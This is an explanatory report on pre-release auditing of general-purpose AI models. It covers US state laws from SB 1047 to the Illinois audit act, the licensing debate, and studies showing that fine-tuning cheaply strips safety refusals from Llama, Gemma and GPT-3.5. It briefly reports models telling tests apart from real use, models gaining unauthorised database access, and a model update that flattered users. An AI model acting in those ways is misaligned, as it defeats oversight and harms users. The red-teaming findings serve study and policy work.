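# Auditing General-Purpose AI Before Release, and the Alternatives of Evaluator Access and Monitoring

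## What a pre-deployment audit checks and how general-purpose models are released

A pre-deployment audit of an AI model is a formal, independent check of the model against set criteria before the public can use it. Release may depend on the result. The idea comes from accounting and worker safety, where independent auditors have long worked. People in the AI industry have asked for such audits too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that companies like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems (quoted in Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024, *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*).

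General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other people can build them into many products. A single check before release does not suit them well, because their developers keep changing them, outsiders modify them, and nobody can list their uses in advance. Proposals for dealing with this differ widely. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, names several, including audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside the companies.

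Bogen (2025) points out in *Assessing AI* that writers often use "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" (attacking a model on purpose to find its weak points) interchangeably. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in software or how often it agrees to help with a weapon. An audit may use evaluations, but it ends in a judgement that other people can rely on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards.

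The main alternatives to the audit are evaluator access and post-deployment monitoring. Evaluator access is the access outside testers are given to the model, its internals, company documents and staff. Monitoring means tracking how people use a released model and what harm results, so that someone can correct the harm. Either can also provide information for an audit.

### One model from training to use

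The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the life of a general-purpose model into six overlapping stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a system, deployment, and monitoring with updates.

In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a set of weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. The weights make up the model, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file.

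Post-training shapes this raw model. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of chosen data at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers fine-tune a model to make it better at programming or medicine, and also to make it refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are one kind of safeguard against misuse. The other kind is outside the weights and includes filters that screen requests and answers, and checks on who holds an account. Developers add these when they turn the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. An auditor who tests the bare model can therefore reach a different verdict from one who tests the system, even though the public sees them as one product.

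By this time the company's own staff are usually using the model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal use usually lasts weeks or months. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months.

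Developers alternate between further training and evaluation throughout this period. Some also let outsiders test a version before release, on terms that vary by model, and this is where evaluator access first matters. A pre-deployment audit comes at the end of the period, when the model is nearly final but unreleased.

After release, the developer continues to fine-tune the model, connect it to new sources of information and adjust the system around it. Once real users arrive, monitoring supplies evidence that no earlier test could. Other developers can also modify the model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another party's model, by fine-tuning it or by adding software that lets it use tools. The modified model, or derivative, may be safer or more dangerous than the original,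 and an audit of the original did not cover it.

### Closed and open-weight release

What a developer can do about a problem it discovers after release depends mainly on who holds the model's weights. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source", though most of their developers withhold the training data and training code.

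The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are free to use for any purpose. The table reduces these to the four that matter most for a developer's control after release.

| Kind of release | Filter requests and answers | Log use | Patch | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App or website | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
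| API | Yes | Yes, but with a narrow view of the products built on it | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
| API that allows fine-tuning | Yes, though customers' training can weaken refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | Only on copies the developer hosts | Only on copies the developer hosts | Can publish a new version, which nobody has to adopt | Can stop distribution, but existing copies remain |

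*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the previous one. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user can still get it from any surviving copy.

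Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. Anyone who runs one can switch off the filters supplied with it. Refusals trained into the weights take only slightly more work to remove. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have used fewer than 100 training examples to reverse even the methods meant to make models resist harmful fine-tuning.

Hardware limits who can use the largest open models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, at a cost of about $200,000. Renting is often easier, though, and small models run on a personal computer. It is doubtful how much protection the hardware barrier gives. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) agrees that modifying the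 largest models takes serious resources, but notes that one well-equipped team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so the order of release steps matters. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and publishes the weights last. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, which Z.AI first gave to vetted security partners and then offered through an API, publishing the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote that framework, so it is describing its own conduct. Still, the sequence shows that an open-weight developer can filter and log use, and correct problems, before publishing the weights.

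Developers can also do some monitoring after they release a model's weights. They can infer what users of downloaded copies may be doing from abuse of comparable closed services, inspect derivatives that people post publicly, and share incident reports. They can also build identifying marks into a model, although Casper and colleagues report that common modifications, such as fine-tuning and compression, can make current marks undetectable. These methods can reveal a type of misuse, but they rarely identify the person responsible and give the developer no way to stop them.

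### Products with one purpose and models with many

AI auditing is often compared to drug regulation. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* contrasts AI companies, which largely judge their own products, with drug companies, which must run clinical trials under rules set by the US Food and Drug Administration. A trial tests one compound, at a stated dose, for a stated condition. The compound does not change between the trial and the pharmacy, and patients cannot alter it the way users can retrain some AI models.

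Software that ranks job applicants is closer to AI but still has one purpose, which makes it easier to audit. An auditor can check whether it favours some groups over others and knows roughly what a bad result would look like. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT judges that the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

An auditor of a general-purpose model does not know what it will be used for. Mökander and colleagues note that earlier AI systems usually had one maker and one use, such as reading radiology images, whereas now one company makes a model and many others adapt it. The range of possible outputs is nearly limitless, and whether an output does harm often depends on the setting. What counts as unjust discrimination, for example, differs between jurisdictions. They conclude that no set of standards could cover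 even most of the harms, and that auditors must also search for risks in an open-ended way.

That makes it difficult to base release on the outcome. Bogen ranks assessments from exploratory to specific. Specific assessments measure a system against a defined requirement, so they can decide access to a market. Exploratory assessments can discover harms that nobody had thought of, but they have no pass mark. A regulator with the power to block a release wants specific assessments, while a general-purpose model needs a good deal of exploratory assessment.

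### Company, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues respond by dividing the work into three layers. Mökander first published this scheme in 2023 with some different co-authors, and it is still a convenient way to sort later laws and proposals.

The first layer is the governance audit, which examines the company. Auditors look at how it manages quality and risk, how it documents its models, where it gets its training data, and who in the organisation is responsible for failures. The second is the model audit, which examines the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it. The proposed tests cover performance across a range of tasks, information security (how easily an attacker can extract training data from the model) and robustness (how the model copes with unexpected or hostile input). The third is the application audit, which examines a product built on the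 model. Auditors check whether the product's purpose is legal and fits the uses the model's developer intended, and then how the product affects people. Since these effects appear over time, the proposal is to continue this layer after launch.

Each layer of auditing depends on the others. Suppose a firm builds a tool that writes up doctors' notes. A model audit might find that the underlying model performs poorly in some languages. An application audit would check whether the firm accounted for patients who speak those languages, and a governance audit would check whether the model's developer has a way to learn about errors that doctors report.

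Strictly speaking, a pre-deployment audit belongs to the model layer. The company layer has its own compliance audit, an independent check of whether a company follows the law or its own safety rules, which need not coincide with a release. Lawmakers have to choose between these layers, and their choice depends partly on whether safety is a property of a model at all, which is disputed. Mökander and colleagues don't favor a single layer. They argue that some risks appear only in an application, while others, such as those from badly sourced training data, are best handled by the model's developer. Brundage and colleagues emphasize the company more, because a model can cause harm even if it never leaves the company.

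Both schemes are weaker for open-weight models. Mökander and colleagues suggest that developers could enforce application audits by making them a condition of access to the model. Developers can do this when they provide access through an API, but not once anyone can download the weights. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposals to closed models and expect only some to apply to open-weight ones.

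### Five practical objections

Most practical objections to pre-deployment audits come down to one of five questions, and real releases and incidents can help to answer them.

The model in use may differ from the one that was audited. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They propose attaching conditions to every finding and letting it lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The problem is worse for models with open weights, and Tse and colleagues tell testers to consider the full range of variants that others might make, including the most dangerous.

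The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, add to the problem. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that their behaviour in use is difficult to predict from such tests alone.

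Testing a model properly takes time and access. It requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do, and this is slow. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a quick test may miss a dangerous ability. According to Brundage and colleagues, when outside assessors rely on non-public information, the developer can strongly influence the timing and scope of their work and what they publish.

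An audit timed for release could come weeks or months after a model begins to pose risks. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure and security controls, and that staff may use versions without the usual safety filters.

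Regulators can fairly easily reach a large company with a known address and a product to sell. Downstream developers are harder to regulate because they range from individuals to corporations all over the world, and Williams and colleagues doubt that one set of rules could suit them all. Under the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a model can count as the provider of a new one, but the AI Office has indicated that it expects very few downstream developers to have a provider's duties.

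## California's SB 1047 and the audit laws that followed it

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks before release and to hire an independent auditor every year. It also set a definite rule for who would be responsible for a model after someone else modified it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws, and only the Illinois law requires an audit.

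### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to "covered models". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill in an online archive of AI policy documents, defines these as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency was to update the operations threshold every year, but the $100 million could change only with inflation.

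The bill required developers to guard against "critical harms", defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; crimes on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight; and other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion kept its definition close to what researchers call marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

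Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary. The protocol had to include a testing procedure and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it; otherwise an auditor would have had little to check.

Under the bill, a developer had to assess before release whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The same rules applied before the developer used the model internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. This partly answers the objection that an audit timed for release comes too late.

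The bill did not require any official or auditor to approve a release, however. The developer would have had to send the state Attorney General a signed statement of compliance no later than 30 days after release. Starting in January 2026, an auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was meeting its duties under the bill, so the auditor might not have looked at a model's pre-release tests until months after its release. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, and the company would have published a redacted version of the audit report.

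If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that only just met the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

### Fine-tuned copies and the limits of a shutdown

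Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. A model fine-tuned with less computing power was a "covered model derivative", as was an unmodified copy or a copy combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm.

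The definition as printed has an odd gap, because it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Suppose three companies fine-tune the same covered model. The first spends $40 million on 4 × 10^25 operations and becomes the developer of a new covered model. The second spends $12 million on 10^25 operations, and its version is a derivative for which the original developer remains responsible. The third spends $1,000, and its version seems to be neither a new covered model nor a derivative.

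That third case matters most for misuse, because removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million. The bill still required a developer's testing procedure to cover "post-training modifications", which included the removal of safeguards, and a court might have found that the original model had materially enabled a harm done with a cheaply modified copy. An earlier draft dealt with the problem more directly. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener) analysis*, it counted a hazardous capability even if that capability would appear only after fine-tuning.

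Under the bill's shutdown duty, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. A company that had published its model's weights could therefore have complied by turning off its own servers while downloaded copies kept running, whereas a company with a closed model could have turned it off for everyone. A rule that also covered downloaded copies would have required something open-weight developers could not do, or in effect banned them.

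The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. A cluster would have counted if it could perform 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Someone running a downloaded model on a few rented chips would have been far below that level.

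### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's thresholds, not to audits. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted any such law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, though he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe.

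The complaint about small models is partly justified. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but a model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. The natural remedy is a broader law, but Newsom also argued that this one was too strict. Senator Wiener pointed to the same tension in a statement from his office, saying that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

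The complaint that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions is weaker. The same general-purpose model that summarises emails may also be able to help attack a power grid. The bill applied strict standards to the model because of the worst things it could do, and its everyday uses don't reduce that danger.

### The case for licences and the case against them

Newsom's point about settings belongs to an older dispute over whether regulators should examine models or only how people use them. A 2023 white paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued for examining models. It proposed safety standards for developing and deploying the most capable ones, and ways to enforce them, including licences. Its central argument, quoted by Howard (2023) in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was that new capabilities can be unpredictable and hard to understand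 without intensive testing, so rules that do not require enough testing before deployment may fail to stop dangerous models. It also argued that separate rules for each industry would probably leave some of the most severe risks uncovered.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and advocate of open-source models, thought this would make things worse. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to withhold the model and offer a restricted service instead. The few companies with full access would then have a large advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them. Others would try to steal the weights or train their own model, which he thought would cost about $100 million. Licences would increase the companies' advantage, because newcomers would need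 permission to compete. Howard also noted that many of the people who wrote the white paper had ties to OpenAI and Google.

Howard wanted governments to regulate use, arguing that a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. But developers can use a model internally before release, and a rule aimed at products on the market would miss the risks of that use. Howard did favour safety checks and audits before someone connects AI to certain kinds of sensitive infrastructure, such as chemical laboratories.

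Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, made a more practical case in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so a government would have to monitor data centres to catch them, and would have to monitor more of them as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. The same fall would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $2.3 million.

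They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, would cost less than $1 million to train, but the figure depends on the price of chips. Training Falcon took 384 Nvidia chips and 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the Amazon prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. A great many organisations could afford even the higher figure, so the argument still holds.

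They concluded that a licence could delay the spread of a given capability by a few years at most, and would make the industry more concentrated. If thousands of apps relied on one company's model, for example, they would share its security flaws. But a few years could be valuable if defenders used them to fix software or prepare for new kinds of attack. Even as older capabilities get cheaper, there is still reason to examine the newest models, because dangerous abilities may appear in them first.

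SB 1047 would have let anyone train a covered model without a license or other permission, and a company able to spend $100 million on computing power could presumably afford an auditor. Howard's warning about a licensing board with control over the technology therefore does not apply to the bill. The argument from falling costs does apply, because the $100 million condition would have stopped covering equally capable models once they cost less than that to train.

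### Whether safety is a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor raised a deeper objection that would apply to any audit meant to declare a model safe. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening harmful links. A phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary work email about a deadline, because the harmful part is the page behind the link. The model that writes the email isn't shown that page, so it could refuse every phishing request only by refusing to write emails.

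They find the same problem in biology and in propaganda. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. In both cases, the model lacks the information needed to distinguish good uses from bad ones, so better training cannot solve the problem. Auditors therefore know, before they run a pre-release test, that people can misuse the model.

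Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents. Even for misuse, they make exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

They still want testing, but they want outside testers to lead it and to look for early warnings of what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers have a reason to avoid such work, because they might find that their model can carry out a hacking campaign they have no way to prevent. Most defences would then be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious sites. They also recommend assessing marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse. At the time, they considered the marginal risk of open models low for automatically finding software flaws and substantial for making intimate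 images of people without their consent. AI has since become far better at hacking, so the judgement about software flaws needs redoing, but the method still makes sense.

They give closed models the advantage in monitoring, because an analyst can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at a real attack as well, while a model has to judge each request as it arrives. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for detecting and reporting misuse. That would cover companies that offer open-weight models as a service, but not people who run them on their own machines.

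Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense in the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He considers blanket statements that rule out any one level unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some refusals belong in the model and O'Keefe agrees that many defences belong elsewhere.

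People still disagree about how many serious risks depend on the model's own abilities. Writing a convincing email takes little ability by current standards, and the harm it does depends almost entirely on context. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and building a working attack takes a great deal of ability, and testers can measure whether a model can do it. A regulator can learn something useful about this second kind of risk from a pre-release evaluation, even if the evaluation cannot predict who will use the model or why. This is a reason to evaluate models before release, but not to treat a pass as proof of safety.

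In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now expect rapid further gains in capability and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still prefer defences that are mostly outside the model. They describe societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected protection against AI risks, and they call for institutional reform. Resilience is especially useful against risks from open-weight models, because a repaired hospital network is safer from every copy of a model, including copies that no developer controls.

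### What three states enacted

The laws that followed SB 1047 rely mainly on disclosure. The table compares the main duties in each law with those in the vetoed bill. A "large" developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a "framework" is a company's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks.

| Law | Before or at release | At other times | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
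| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Assess the model for critical harm, keep test records, add safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Safety protocol and means of shutdown before training; yearly statement of compliance; report incidents within 72 hours | Yearly, from 2026 |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Publish basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers follow a framework and report on risks from internal use, normally every three months; all report incidents within 15 days | None |
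| RAISE Act, New York (effective January 2027) | Same report as in California | Same framework and internal-use reports; report incidents within 72 hours; large developers file ownership details every two years | None |
| SB 315, Illinois (signed 2026) | Same report as in California | Similar framework and internal-use reports; report incidents within 72 hours; large developers file ownership details every year | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |

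Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new law kept the faults he had found in SB 1047. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and makes no more allowance for the setting in which people use a model. It even includes a finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. The new law dropped SB 1047's ban on risky releases, shutdown duty, special rule for expensive fine-tuning and audit requirement.

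In July 2025, the bill still required yearly audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, explained that the audits would start only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. By September, the bill no longer required them. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

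SB 53 imposes only light requirements at release. A developer must publish its report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available. A large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but may lawfully report that none were. The reporting duty also covers open-weight releases, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a company can arrange early testing without triggering the reporting duty.

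The framework has more legal force than the report because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework commits the company to outside testing before every release, skipping a test breaks the law. But the company chooses the commitment, and it can later weaken it as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A cautious company therefore takes on stricter legal duties than a careless one, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

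*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, examines how to put SB 53 into practice. The paper, published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, presents the law as a response to a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed to risks. Those risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasoning behind them, and government bodies check the claims.

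They find that much depends on early choices about which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Two of them now work for organizations the report concerns, one at the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports and the other at Anthropic. Still, the report's call for stronger verification fits the text of the law, which gives officials summaries and incident reports and protects employees who report dangers, but doesn't require anyone independent to check a company's work.

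New York also scaled back its law. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if deployment created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An amendment in March 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

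The final act has no such bar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the frameworks and transparency reports it requires are identical to California's. New York's act goes further than California's law in some places. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new state office will be able to issue regulations, including additional reporting requirements, and that fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

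### The yearly audit in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the framework duty starts the same day, while most of the other provisions take effect a year earlier.

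The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires the auditor to have access to technical experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read the materials on its premises.

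The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it fell short, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the full report on request, but the Illinois Senate's text allows redactions in the Attorney General's copy too.

This audit could catch a company that promised tests and did not run them, or that published a misleading summary of the results. Outsiders would struggle to discover either from public documents. But the auditor judges the company against the company's own framework, so a company with low standards can pass. The text also doesn't require the auditor to test any model. Because the audit is yearly, a company could release a model, update it several times and replace it between audits. If the model were open-weight,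 people would already have downloaded the weights by the time an auditor found that the company had skipped a safety test.

A failed audit does not by itself stop a release. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports. The Senate's text comes closest to a licence in its rule that, from 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

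The scope of the Illinois law may matter as much as the quality of its audits. CDT thinks New York City's law on auditing hiring tools covers too little to have changed much. Illinois requires audits only for catastrophic risks, and only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue whose models passed 10^26 operations in training. A smaller company that trained an equally powerful model would not need an auditor or a published framework. It would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it could put the weights online after publishing little more than its contact details and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions.

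## Llama and other open models: how cheaply safety training is removed

An audit of an open-weight model doesn't cover the copies that people modify later. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much it costs to modify a copy so that it answers requests the original refused. In the cheapest experiments, it cost less than a dollar.

The term "fine-tuning" covers several kinds of change. Someone can remove a model's refusals on purpose, or a company can weaken them without noticing while training the model for a harmless job. Fine-tuning can also give a model new abilities. Researchers have measured deliberate removal and accidental loss well, but the Llama experiments provide little evidence about new dangerous abilities.

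### Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3

Meta hired over 350 people for just one stage of the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, which it published in 2023, and had testers attack the model over several months. In October of that year, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ten training examples were enough to undo much of that work. The same examples worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API.

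Two teams with some members in common then modified larger versions of Llama 2-Chat. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) used the version with 13 billion weights (13B), and *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) used the largest. (LoRA is a common low-cost form of fine-tuning.) *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) repeated the work on Llama 3.

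| Experiment | Model | Cost and time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Under $0.20 | Harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Five training steps | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 50.0% |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Under $200, tens of hours | Refusals fell from 99% to 2% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200, one chip | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% |
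| Volkov | Llama 3 8B | Under $0.50, 5 minutes | Significantly fewer refusals |
| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50, 45 minutes | Significantly fewer refusals |

The percentages are not all comparable. Qi and colleagues gave each model 330 harmful requests, drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every reply from 1 to 5. They counted only replies that scored 5 as "harmful answers", so a weak answer might not count even if the model had not refused. The other teams counted refusals. Gade and colleagues did so partly by searching the replies to 520 requests for stock phrases such as "I cannot". They criticised this set as repetitive, since 24 of the requests were variations on building a bomb, so they wrote a second set of 783 and hired three people to judge the replies without knowing which model had written them. The modified model complied with about 99.5%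 of requests in most categories.

The $200 and $2.50 prices are not directly comparable, because Lermen and colleagues' $200 was an upper limit that covered making the training data as well as renting the chip, while Volkov reused data from the earlier projects. Still, Volkov puts the computing time at hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He also got the small Llama 3 model to comply in half an hour on a free online service. The result is a file of under 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copy of Llama, so only one person has to do the work.

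Most of these authors had ties to Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that wants developers to take the risk seriously. Qi and colleagues, working separately at universities and IBM, reached a compatible result.

Gade and colleagues estimated that Meta spent about $553,000 on computing power to train the 13B model, at least 2,700 times what they spent to undo its refusals. An auditor who certified those refusals would have certified behavior that was cheap to remove.

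The GPT-3.5 result shows that a closed model can have the same problem if customers can fine-tune it. OpenAI screened customers' training data, but its checks flagged none of 100 openly harmful examples. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI before they published, so it could tighten those checks. Meta had no such remedy for downloaded copies of Llama 2.

### Meta and Google models in 2026

Safeguards on newer models have been no harder to remove. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, published tests on models from Meta and Google. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware, according to the report carried by The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused.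 An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 gave advice on a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

The newspaper gave examples but no refusal rates, so its test shows how easy removal has become but not how completely it worked. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how completely such removal works. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 40 attempts for each pairing of model and method. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how specific and convincing it was. An altered model counted only if it kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

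All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one method, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the models were small, but the team also ran a few trials on larger ones. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 under a method that took the 8B version to 0.83, so size gave no protection. Hossain, who led the study, concluded in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences do not seem strong enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe no matter who modifies it.

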